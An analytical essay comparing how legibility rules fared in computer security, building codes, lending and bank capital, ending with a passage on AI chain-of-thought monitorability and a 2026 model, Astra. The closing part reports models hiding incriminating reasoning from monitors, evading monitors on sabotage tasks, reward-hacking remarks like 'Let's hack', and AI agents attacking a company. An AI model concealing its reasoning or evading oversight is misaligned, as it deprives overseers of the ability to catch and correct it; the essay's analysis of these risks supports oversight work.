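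The VAX processor made this difficult. Several of its instructions could depend on or affect the real machine's protected state without alerting the kernel, so a program inside a virtual machine could have escaped the kernel's control. VMS was also designed to use all four of the processor's privilege levels, but the kernel needed the highest for itself. Digital's engineers changed the processor's microcode, the lowest layer of its instructions, and fitted each virtual machine's four levels into the remaining three. The finished kernel had roughly 50,000 lines of code, which would have taken almost 90 person-years to read at the pace of the Darlington inspection.

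*A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel*, which Paul Karger and four colleagues published in 1991, suggests that the engineers succeeded. The kernel ran well enough for them to do much of their development work in virtual machines on top of it. But Digital had spent most of a decade on the project, and by then offices were connecting their machines by Ethernet, which the kernel did not support. The maker of an ordinary operating system could just write a network driver, but any addition to the trusted part of an A1 system also meant revising the specification and the evidence that the code matched it.

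Digital cancelled the kernel around 1990, as it was reaching customers for trials, because the company expected too few sales to justify the expense. The US government had created class A1 but rarely insisted on it. A 1987 federal policy set agencies a target of only C2, four classes lower, by 1992, which ordinary commercial systems could meet. The government also restricted exports of systems in the highest classes, which reduced the market abroad.

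The project's engineering remained of interest after the product ended. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from it on access control, layering, keeping the trusted part small, and verification. Steve Lipner managed the work at Digital and Mary Ellen Zurko was one of its engineers, so their view of its quality is not neutral.

The cancellation fits the competition argument well, but it's hard to say how much legibility contributed to the failure. Cheaper workstations were taking customers from the whole VAX line, and a secure version would have suffered with it. Digital might also have sold more if it had finished five years earlier or included networking from the start. The market's longer record is stronger evidence. Karger had helped find serious weaknesses in Multics in the early 1970s, yet Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty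 Years Later*, judged that Multics had been more secure than the systems in use almost three decades later. Buyers had had plenty of time to reward security that experts could check, but most had put other things first.

### What would keep the rule in place

Ontario Hydro passed the cost of the Darlington inspection on to its customers without losing them to another utility, because it was a public company with a near-monopoly on generating Ontario's electricity. Germany's election officials had no competitors either. Both rules survived partly because the organisations that had to obey them faced no competition.

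When firms are racing, an overseer can reduce the pressure by confining the rule to a few critical parts. In the two-firm game, a firm gained 1 by going opaque. If the rule covers only a tenth of the product and the gain shrinks in proportion, an expected penalty just above 0.1 is enough to deter it. This requires a critical part that designers can separate from the rest and that can stop the harm, as Darlington's shutdown systems could. Someone also has to defend the boundary, because firms will want to classify as much as possible as non-critical, and each new feature gives them a chance to argue for it.

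Large purchasers can have the same effect as a regulator if they insist on legible products and pay extra for them. In the game, a premium of more than 1 has the same effect as a penalty of more than 1. If only a fifth of the market cares about legibility, those purchasers must each pay a premium of more than 5 to make up for the rest. Digital could not count on such a premium because the agencies that were supposed to want A1 could buy something cheaper. A purchaser's requirement works only if its own staff cannot easily get an exemption. It also helps if the maker doesn't have to maintain a special version for a few careful buyers. Karger and Schell point out that Multics included its security features as standard for all customers, which spread the cost.

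Liability makes the firm pay when an opaque design does harm. Suppose the design has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 5,000. The expected loss is 5, which exceeds the gain of 1 from using it, so a firm that had to pay in full would stay legible. But if the firm owns only 500, its expected loss is just 0.5, and it chooses the opaque design. Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to stay legible, provided that insurers can cover the loss and inspect what they insure. Courts also have to trace the harm to the design, which is harder when nobody understands it, so ordinary liability may reward opacity. A legislature could presume that the maker is at fault unless it can explain what happened.

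A rule that binds every competitor is the most direct answer to the two-firm game, because a firm that obeys it no longer falls behind. Under Google's ban on obfuscated extensions, every developer who wants to be in the Chrome store faces the same reviewers, and Google can remove anyone who cheats. The Linux kernel's developers are in a similar position with eBPF programs, so the large companies that wanted longer programs had to persuade the developers to allow them.

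Governments have less control over who competes. They can apply the rule to everything sold in their territory, including imports, just as the FDA requires approval of foreign drugs. This protects domestic firms at home as long as inspectors can examine foreign designs and officials can block the ones they refuse. In countries without the rule, however, those firms still compete against rivals whose designs are opaque. A government that hears about lost exports may then relax its requirement. Governments retreat from rules for many reasons, as the withdrawal of American lending guidance and the delays to bank-capital rules show.

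A government cannot use market access to pressure a rival state that builds opaque weapons for its own use, the case that most worries people in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Only an agreement between the states could bind both, and each would need to detect cheating before it fell dangerously far behind. Arms-control inspectors can count missiles without learning how they work. But to check that a foreign army understands its own weapons, they would have to see the designs and question the people responsible for them, which would reveal the secrets the army most wants to keep. States might instead agree to limit something visible from outside, such as the number of automated weapons or the speed at which factories produce them. That would slow the race without requiring anyone to understand the designs, and would give overseers more time to try.

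## What happened to such rules in building, lending and banking

In the 1980s, New Zealand builders complained about the cost of following their towns' bylaws, and in 1991 Parliament replaced the rules. The two-firm game suggests that these builders should have been able to accept a strict rule, because none of them would lose work to a rival who ignored it. Every builder in a town had to follow the same bylaws, and houses are hard to import.

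### New Zealand's leaky homes

The old bylaws were a *prescriptive code*, which names the permitted materials, dimensions or methods, so that an inspector can compare the building with the list. In *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) recount how the industry protested about rising costs at a forum in 1982. The government later set up a commission, which found that 19 departments administered more than 30 Acts and that builders had little scope to use cheaper alternatives.

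The Building Act 1991 introduced a performance-based code from January 1993. The code set out what a building had to achieve, such as keeping out moisture that could make people ill, and left the method to the builder. Builders could follow one of the official, prescriptive "acceptable solutions", which councils had to accept. They could instead propose an "alternative solution", but the council or a private certifier then had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would meet the code.

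This kept default-deny, since nobody could lawfully build without consent. A cautious council could have treated the test as a legibility requirement and refused any wall whose behaviour in the rain it could not predict, but most councils were less cautious. Hunn and colleagues found that it had usually been too easy to get new kinds of cladding approved. Officials often lacked the skill to judge them, so they relied on product appraisals and on "producer statements", in which designers, engineers or builders vouch that work meets the code. Sometimes the officials checked nothing else.

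From the mid-1990s many New Zealanders bought Mediterranean-style houses with flat plaster-like walls, balconies and no eaves. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that wind drove rain into cracks and joints, and because many of the walls had no drainage cavity behind the cladding, the water stayed there and rotted the frame. Hunn and colleagues saw frames that had largely rotted away within two years. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the cost of repairs at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, assuming 42,000 failed dwellings, but the firm thought the number could be anywhere from 22,000 to 89,000.

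Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, observe that many people treat the episode as the classic example of how not to introduce performance-based rules. But the code was only one of several causes:

- **Fashion.** Eaves keep rain off a wall, and buyers wanted houses without them. The style also allowed a bigger house on an expensive plot.
- **Timber.** From 1995 builders often used untreated pine for the frame. According to Building Performance's *Weathertightness guide to diagnosis of leaky buildings*, this made the damage from leaks worse. It did not let the water in.
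- **Inspection.** The law did not oblige councils to inspect at any particular stage, and few looked at a wall before the cladding covered it. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how fast.

The best evidence against the code is a comparison that Hunn and colleagues made in passing. Large firms that built standard houses with familiar details, which inspectors already understood, generally avoided leaks, while one-off houses and developers' apartment blocks did not. The standard houses were also more traditional in shape, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of familiarity from the benefit of eaves.

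Builders could also go wrong by following the officially approved method. The acceptable solution for moisture let them weatherproof joints with sealant, and Hunn and colleagues saw a lot of damage in walls that relied on sealant. British Columbia had a similar crisis under a different system of regulation. Layton cites the political scientist Peter May, who thinks New Zealand would have had leaks under the old code too, but officials would probably have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

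Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, gives a reason to agree with May. Under the old system, committees of technical experts and community representatives revised the standards gradually. The Act handed much harder decisions to councils, certifiers and builders, who lacked the expertise to make them. Nobody formally assessed the risks of the new cladding or systematically tracked how it performed. The code therefore contributed mainly by letting a bad combination of materials spread for years before anyone with authority noticed.

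Even so, the change may have been worth making. Layton points out that NZ$11.3 billion is the repair bill, which is different from the net cost of the reform, and he roughly calculates how much of the bill to charge to the reform:

| Step | Cost (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Repair bill in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Converted to 1991 prices | 5.6 |
| Discounted to 1991 at 8% a year | 1.9 |
| Less three years of leaks that the old code would also have allowed | 1.46 |
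| Less sales tax, which only moves money around | 1.30 |
| Plus an allowance for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

New Zealanders put up buildings worth NZ$77.44 billion, in 1991 prices, between 1993 and 2005. Layton concludes that the reform could have paid for itself if it raised building productivity by about 1.8%. This figure is too low, because he discounts the cost of repairs but not the value of construction. If construction was spread evenly over the period, treating both the same way raises the figure to about 3.5%. He also leaves out illness and distress, which he says are hard to quantify. A gain of 3.5% is still possible, and Hunn and colleagues, who judged the Act "fundamentally sound", found ample evidence that it had encouraged innovation.

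Many developers wound up their companies before the owners could sue them. Councils could not do this, and a negligent council had to cover the shares of any other liable parties who could not pay. Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004, which Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes as still performance-based but more conservative.

The councils' caution then drew complaints. In August 2025 the building minister, Chris Penk, argued that councils hesitated to approve work because they feared liability, and that a typical house cost 50% more to build than in Australia, as Scoop's *Biggest Building Consent System Reform In Decades* reports. The opposition leader broadly supported his plans but wanted protection against another leaky-homes disaster, according to RNZ (2025).

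New Zealand is now loosening its rules again. New Zealand Parliament's *Building and Construction Sector (Self-certification by Plumbers and Drainlayers) Amendment Bill* (2026) summarises an Act of 1 June 2026 that reduces inspections by letting plumbers and drainlayers certify their own work. A larger bill had its first reading in July. It would make each party liable only for its own share of a loss, and would require warranties on new homes and insurance for designers, according to a notice from the business ministry, MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. A Cabinet paper from MBIE proposes a separate law to let builders certify entire houses. The warranties suggest that politicians still remember the leaks, but they compensate owners after a failure that an inspector might have prevented.

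### England's ban on combustible walls

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

England had also used a performance-based code since the 1980s. The outer walls of a building had to "adequately resist the spread of fire". A designer could show that they would by choosing materials that met the official guidance, or by paying for a test in which engineers set fire to a full-scale section of the wall. Industry guidance also accepted a desktop study, in which an expert argued from tests on other walls that the proposed one would pass. This was cheap, but the building inspector had to trust an expert's inference about a wall that nobody had fire-tested.

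Since 21 December 2018, all the main materials in the outer walls of new residential blocks have had to belong to one of the top two European classes for reaction to fire, A1 or A2. The rule applies to blocks with a storey at least 18 metres above the ground, and it exempts some components, such as window frames and seals. A combustible panel is not allowed in such a wall even if a desktop study or a successful full-scale test supports its use.

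This is a prescriptive code, and it is narrower than a legibility requirement because nobody has to understand how the whole wall would behave in a fire. But it helps a weak overseer in the same way, because any inspector can check a certificate to see whether a material is in the right class, while few people can predict how fire will spread through layers of panel, cavity and insulation.

Survivors, bereaved families and architects pressed for a ban. In May 2018 Judith Hackitt, the engineer who led the government's review of building safety, instead recommended a system that would still judge buildings by outcomes but make particular people responsible for them. Ministers decided to impose a ban anyway, and it took effect 18 months after the fire.

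The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published by Martin Moore-Bick and his colleagues in September 2024, provides strong evidence against relying on tests that proposers can manipulate. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a wall it was testing and left them out of its account of the test. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed how badly they burned when folded into the shape used on the tower. As Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, these companies misled overseers about how their products performed.

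The inquiry also found that the government had ignored warnings. Tests in 2001 had shown that panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but officials did not publish the results or tighten the guidance. In the years before the fire, ministers were so eager to reduce regulation that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Civil servants were responding to ministers who believed that rules were holding back the economy, and this pressure arose without British firms having to race a foreign rival.

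The ban closed a route that Grenfell's designers had not used, which weakens the case for it in one respect. Nobody had put the tower's wall through a full-scale test or commissioned a desktop study of it. The architects, contractors, fire consultants and council inspectors had each failed to check it properly, and some had assumed that somebody else would. The ban would still have helped, because an inspector who only has to look for a certificate is more likely to notice that one is missing.

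The official guidance was also faulty. It let designers choose outer panels by a test of how the surface behaved, so a panel with polyethylene behind a thin skin of aluminium could pass. New Zealand's official advice on sealants was similarly mistaken. Inspectors applying a prescriptive code don't have to judge materials themselves, but they depend on the code's writers to have judged them correctly.

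The inquiry's proposals relied more on experts than the ban does. It recommended that a registered fire engineer prepare a safety strategy for each higher-risk building. It also said that defining higher-risk buildings by height alone is arbitrary, a criticism that applies equally to the ban's 18-metre limit.

Much of the burden of the ban's legibility requirement falls on timber construction. In 2009 architects completed a nine-storey block at Murray Grove in London with walls and floors of cross-laminated timber, made of boards glued together in crossed layers. Timber cannot reach class A2, so a developer could not now build the block with the same outer walls. The developer could still use timber inside, but using another material for the outer walls would remove much of the advantage of making the whole structure from one kind of panel.

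Supporters of timber object that the ban treats a thick structural panel like plastic foam. Thick timber chars slowly and at a fairly predictable rate, and using it in place of concrete can reduce carbon emissions. Some of the buildings the ban prevents would probably have been safe, so they are false refusals. In 2023 the government published a plan to encourage building with timber but did not lift the ban.

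Makers of blinds and awnings were more successful, for a while. In 2019 the High Court struck out the part of the ban that covered their products, because ministers had not consulted them properly. In 2022 ministers restricted those products again, extended the ban to hotels and hostels, and forbade panels like Grenfell Tower's on buildings of any height.

Most builders had little reason to fight the ban. It applies to everyone who puts up a tall block in England, so no builder can undercut the others by using cheaper panels. They could also see how expensive mistakes were. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported an official estimate that making dangerous cladding safe on blocks more than 11 metres high would cost £16.6 billion.

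### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to explain credit rejections since the 1970s. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and soon amended it to entitle rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the required score.

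The official commentary on the regulation suggests ways to find the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and reports the factors where she fell furthest short. If she scored 40 points for payment history against an average of 70, and 50 for income against an average of 55, the lender should name payment history first.

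Lenders can readily give reasons for refusing a loan when the credit score is a sum of separate points. In a model made of hundreds of decision trees, the effect of income may depend on age, debts and the applicant's other details, so income has no fixed number of points. Lenders can use software to estimate how much each factor contributed, but different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

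In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act against many lenders, warned lenders in a circular not to use algorithms too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It added that not understanding their own methods was no defence. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned them not to choose the closest reason on a standard form if it was not the real one. On the Bureau's reading, the duty to explain was close to a legibility requirement for credit models.

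The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its new leaders wanted to issue less guidance and reduce the burden of compliance. Business groups had long complained that the Bureau used guidance to make rules without consulting them.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that gives vague or false reasons still breaks the law, even if its model is complicated. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed major changes to Regulation B's rules on how to prove discrimination and which special lending programmes to allow, but it did not propose changing the duty to give reasons. Only Congress can repeal the duty in the Act.

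Lenders may nevertheless have less to fear, because federal regulators can reduce the expected penalty by pursuing fewer cases, even if the law stays the same. But rejected applicants can also sue to enforce the duty, and states can act under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used an algorithm, over allegations that included giving inadequate reasons for refusals.

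Lenders have put up with the duty for half a century partly because it is a fairly light burden. They can keep a complicated model if they can produce reasons that survive a challenge. The duty has never limited them to five variables, the restriction that reduced accuracy so much in Blattner and colleagues' experiments. This flexibility also means that the duty protects borrowers less than a strict legibility requirement would, because a plausible list of reasons can hide a good deal about how a model works.

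European law gives people a broader right. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, cited trade secrets and would not explain it fully. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how.

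The judges added that a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, and that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The firm therefore cannot settle the question by keeping its formula secret, as Germany's interior ministry had tried to do with voting machine documents.

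The EU has postponed a newer requirement of this kind. Its AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's credit as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that lenders can interpret the output and a person can oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed were late. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a law postponing the duties had taken effect on the 27th. Systems such as credit scoring now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028.

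The Austrian woman's right came from the EU's data-protection law, which had applied since 2018, and not from the AI Act, so the postponement did not take it away.

### Banks that measured their own risk

The competition argument fits banking best. A bank has to finance part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers generally consider it an expensive way to fund loans. A country that requires more capital than others do may put its own banks at a disadvantage.

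The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, sets international standards for bank capital. It cannot enforce them, so each country must turn them into law. Its first standard, in 1988, used a short list of fixed weights. A company loan counted in full, a mortgage counted at half its value, and capital had to be at least 8% of the weighted total. Anyone could check the calculation, but a loan to a strong company counted the same as a loan to a weak one.

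In 2004 the committee allowed banks to estimate risks with their own models if their supervisors approved. This let banks distinguish good loans from bad ones, but it also rewarded them for using models that found less risk. Supervisors had trouble keeping up with the models. In a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that a large bank might need more than 200 million calculations to work out its capital. He reported that a crude ratio of capital to total assets had been better than risk-based measures at identifying the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis.

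The Basel Committee tested the models in 2013 by asking 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their answers differed so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10% could have reported anything from 8% to 12% by using another bank's estimates. The committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' published figures reflected real differences in what they owned.

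Simple mistakes can also go unnoticed in models. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for a trading unit whose positions were growing quickly, and the unit's reported risk fell by about half. The bank's investigators later found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The unit lost about $6.2 billion that year.

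In December 2017 the committee agreed to bar banks from using their own models for some risks, including fraud and system failures, and to limit their use for loans to large companies. Banks could still use their models for everything else, but the committee required each bank's weighted total to be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard weights.

Suppose a bank's loans come to £100 billion under the standard risk weights and £50 billion under its own model. At 8%, it would need £8 billion of capital by the standard method and £4 billion by its own. The floor raises the model's weighted total to £72.5 billion and the required capital to £5.8 billion, so the bank still gains from its model, but much less. Supervisors can be sure, without understanding the model, that it cannot reduce the bank's required capital by more than 27.5%.

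This is a useful alternative to refusing an opaque design, because it limits how much a firm can gain from the opacity. It works only if the overseer has a simple measure to use instead. The standard weights are also crude, and European banks objected that the floor would penalise them for holding many safe mortgages, which American banks more often sell.

The committee wanted the floor to start in 2022 and reach its full level in 2027. It postponed both dates by a year because of the pandemic. National governments then made their own changes:

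- **United States.** In July 2023 regulators proposed a version that would have raised large banks' capital by about 16%. The banks campaigned hard against it, with television advertisements among other things. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr offered to reduce the increase to about 9% for the biggest banks. At the end of 2025 there was still no final rule.
- **European Union.** Most of the package took effect in January 2025, but the floor will not reach its full level until 2030, and some concessions last into the 2030s. The EU twice put off the rules on trading risk, first to 2026 and then to 2027, so that its banks would not face stricter rules than their foreign rivals.
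- **United Kingdom.** In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the British version by a year, to January 2027, so that it could see what the Americans would do. In July it delayed the rules on banks' own models for trading risk until 2028.

This closely resembles the two-firm game, with regulators as the players. Officials in London and Brussels delayed because others had delayed or might do so, and each delay gave the others another reason to wait. They did not justify the delays by claiming that the banks' models had become easier to check.

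But the United States also offers the best evidence against the argument. In 2010 Congress passed the Collins Amendment, which makes the largest American banks calculate their required capital both with their own models and by a standard method, and hold the larger amount. The standard method therefore sets a floor of 100%, though American regulators use a different standard method from the one the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. The amendment has survived more than a decade of lobbying, and American banks have remained among the most profitable in the world.

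### Which rules lasted

The cases differ in whether a disaster prompted the rule, how firmly the law fixed it, and what happened to it.

| Rule | Disaster behind it | Legal position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's prescriptive bylaws | None recent | Local law | Replaced in 1991 |
| New Zealand's stricter 2004 system | Leaky homes | Act of Parliament | Partly loosened in 2026 |
| England's ban on combustible walls | Grenfell fire | Regulations in force | Kept and extended |
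| American reasons for refusing credit | None | Act of Congress | Kept |
| American guidance on complex algorithms | None | Guidance | Withdrawn after three years |
| European right to an explanation | None | Regulation in force | Strengthened in court |
| European duties on high-risk AI | None | Enacted but not yet in force | Postponed |
| Basel limits on banks' models | 2008 crisis | International standard | Delayed and softened |
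| American floor under banks' models | 2008 crisis | Act of Congress | Kept |

A visible disaster helps, but timing may matter more. The 2008 crisis did far more economic damage than the Grenfell fire, yet the Basel limits still slipped. England adopted its ban within 18 months of the fire, and Congress passed the Collins Amendment less than two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The Basel Committee took nine years to agree on its floor, and by then fewer voters were angry with banks.

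Whether a rule was legally binding explains more about whether it survived. Every rule in the table that survived intact was already binding, and most let someone other than the responsible agency enforce them. The Bureau could withdraw its circulars in a day, but not the Act. Likewise, the FDA relaxed its guidance on medical software in 2026, while Congress's four criteria did not change. Duties that have not yet taken effect are especially easy to postpone, because no firm has paid to comply and nobody has come to rely on them. However, New Zealand's bylaws were also binding, and the industry got rid of them after about ten years of complaints.

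Who pays for a rule matters more to its survival than how much it costs. The English ban is expensive for timber suppliers and a few architects, who have little influence. The Basel limits threatened a few very large banks that could afford a national campaign. In New Zealand, almost everyone who wanted a house bore the cost, so ministers could win votes by reducing it.

Competition between countries clearly weakened the rules on bank models, and complaints about competitiveness helped to delay the AI Act. Such competition had little to do with the leaky homes or the laxity before Grenfell, where the pressure came from people at home who wanted cheaper buildings and fewer rules. A rule can also fail without an aggressive rival. The US government, for example, seldom insisted on the security class that Digital had aimed for with its VAX kernel. A rule that binds all competitors is therefore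 safer than a voluntary one, but it still needs people who are willing to defend it.

Nine rules are too few to show which of these explanations is right, especially when several apply to the same case. The sample is also biased toward failures, because people write long reports about them. Layton notes that Britain, Japan and Australia changed to performance-based building codes at about the same time as New Zealand. Most of the buildings that officials approved under those codes have never been the subject of an inquiry. If governments relaxed 100 such rules and three of the changes ended in disaster, someone who relied on official inquiries would hear only about those three.

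The bias also hides the harm that strict rules do. Nobody holds an inquiry into the timber towers that English architects never designed, or the borrowers whom a better but less explicable model would have accepted. Some failures also take years to appear. New Zealand's inquiry reported almost ten years after the new code took effect, so a government's decision to relax a rule in 2025 could look harmless throughout 2026 and still cause failures later.

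## Whether AI developers should be barred from building models whose reasoning cannot be read

The companies that build the most capable AI models follow an informal legibility rule by trying to keep the models reasoning in text that people can read. No disaster prompted this rule and no law enforces it, so the histories of building, lending and banking suggest it will be hard to keep. In September 2026 many AI safety researchers feared that OpenAI had just broken it.

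### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all the most capable models are Transformers. A Transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a new token, it passes numbers up through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. At the top it picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts again at the bottom with the longer text.

Results move only upwards through a model's layers during a pass, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take one after another. If a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 200 steps that each depend on the one before, the model needs four passes even if every layer completes a step. Results from the top layer can return to the bottom only as tokens, so the model has to write down notes, which form its chain of thought, after each of the first three passes.

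Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning gives overseers an unusual opportunity. The paper's 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They pointed out that a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on hard tasks, and often writes out its reasoning on easier ones anyway. People can usually understand the text because the model first learned language by imitating human writing.

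Models that misbehave have often written down their intentions in their chain of thought, in remarks as plain as "Let's hack". Developers therefore use a second AI model, called a monitor, to read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Researchers call a model *monitorable* if this works well. Chains of thought are also useful after an accident. An expert quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading them was one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

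### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought is only a partial record of a model's reasoning. A model can do a short task without writing anything down, and on a long one it may write down only the harmless part. Korbak and colleagues think that the worst harms, such as sabotage that has to go unnoticed, probably take planning that a model must write out. But they leave the question open, because some dangerous actions need little planning. A model with access to a hospital's records could delete them with one command.

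The way developers train a model also affects how much its chain of thought reveals. Rewarding the model only for good answers, without grading its reasoning, gives it no incentive to hide a bad intention. But if developers penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious words and carry on with the behaviour.

This makes it hard to demand legibility from a model the way Canada's nuclear regulator demanded it from Ontario Hydro. An overseer who rewards clear and respectable reasoning may get text that pleases her but no longer shows how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out grading the reasoning, since it might make models safer in other ways, but they want more research on the trade-off first.

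OpenAI has hidden full chains of thought from its customers since its first reasoning model. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on them, but mainly wanted to avoid pressure to tidy them up. Without that pressure, an overseer can trust the text more, so keeping it from the public can help oversight. This differs from the case of elections, which Germany's constitutional court wanted every citizen to be able to check.

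Even a developer that tries not to influence a model's reasoning during training can do so by mistake. OpenAI has admitted that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

### How much a model can compute before it writes

Some newer designs let a model reason for longer without writing. A *looped Transformer* (the technique is also called *recurrent depth*) passes results through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. A more radical design feeds the numbers from the last layer back into the first, so the model can reason indefinitely without turning its results into words. Researchers call reasoning in such numbers *neuralese*.

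To compare these designs, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called *opaque serial depth*. This is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can do, each depending on the last, without passing a result through readable text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out detailed rules for calculating it. For an ordinary Transformer the depth is roughly

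layers × (4 log₂ *w* + log₂ *c* + 17),

where *w* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, *c* is how many tokens it can take in, and both logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms appear because Redwood Research counts operations that combine two numbers at a time. Adding up eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, and log₂ 8 = 3.

A hypothetical model with 60 layers, a *w* of 8,192 and a *c* of 131,072 has a depth of 5,160, because each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86. The table shows how changes to the design affect the depth.

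| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, accepting twice as much text | 5,220 |
| 120 layers | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, looped ten times | 51,600 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 passes in neuralese | 5,160,000 |

Among openly available models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly because developers have improved their models mostly by letting them write more. A developer who switched to neuralese could therefore increase depth more in one model than the whole industry has in years.

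An overseer can calculate the depth from a design before anyone trains the model, so it is a convenient basis for a rule. But it measures only how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, not how well the model uses that capacity or whether training has made its written reasoning misleading. Redwood Research concedes that a model whose chain of thought had turned into gibberish would get the same score. The measure also exaggerates the depth of at least one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because that model does long chains of trivial calculations.

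### The argument over Astra

In 2025 Korbak and colleagues called the readability of chains of thought "fragile" and named new architectures as one of the threats to it. They advised developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release, but they did not ask for a ban.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, went slightly further in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. This preference should last until researchers can learn as much from *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal numbers. The brief adds that other considerations may override its advice. This leaves developers a lot of freedom, since they consider a new architecture only when all else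 is not equal, usually because it is cheaper or better.

On 1 September The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Within hours Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He was arguing that OpenAI had used little enough that the model still writes down most of its reasoning.

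Some of the most alarmed critics were relieved, reasonably, because a model that reasoned entirely in neuralese would be thousands of times deeper than GPT-4. But a factor of two still matters. In the earlier example, going from 60 layers to 120 lets the model finish the 200-step problem in two passes instead of four, so it writes one note instead of three. Redwood Research considers a doubling equivalent to years of ordinary growth in depth. Outsiders also cannot check the factor of two, because OpenAI has not published the design of either model.

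Other critics worried less about Astra than about the models that might follow it. OpenAI could add more loops to a later model, and other developers might copy the technique and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

OpenAI then confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor, whatever the reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, states that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the longer safety report, which describes a "substantial decrease"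 in monitorability. The decrease also affected monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March, had reported a much more encouraging finding.

One of the reasons OpenAI gave for releasing the model anyway was that it had found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning in innocent-looking text. The danger may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the release, disputes this inference because notes can help with a harmful task without looking harmful.

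OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved. When it simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on how much misbehaviour monitors catch as well as how much occurs. If monitors had caught 80% of the earlier model's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would have received half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. That example is extreme, and OpenAI's researchers say that monitors which see both actions and reasoning still work reliably in practice.

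### What made Astra harder to monitor

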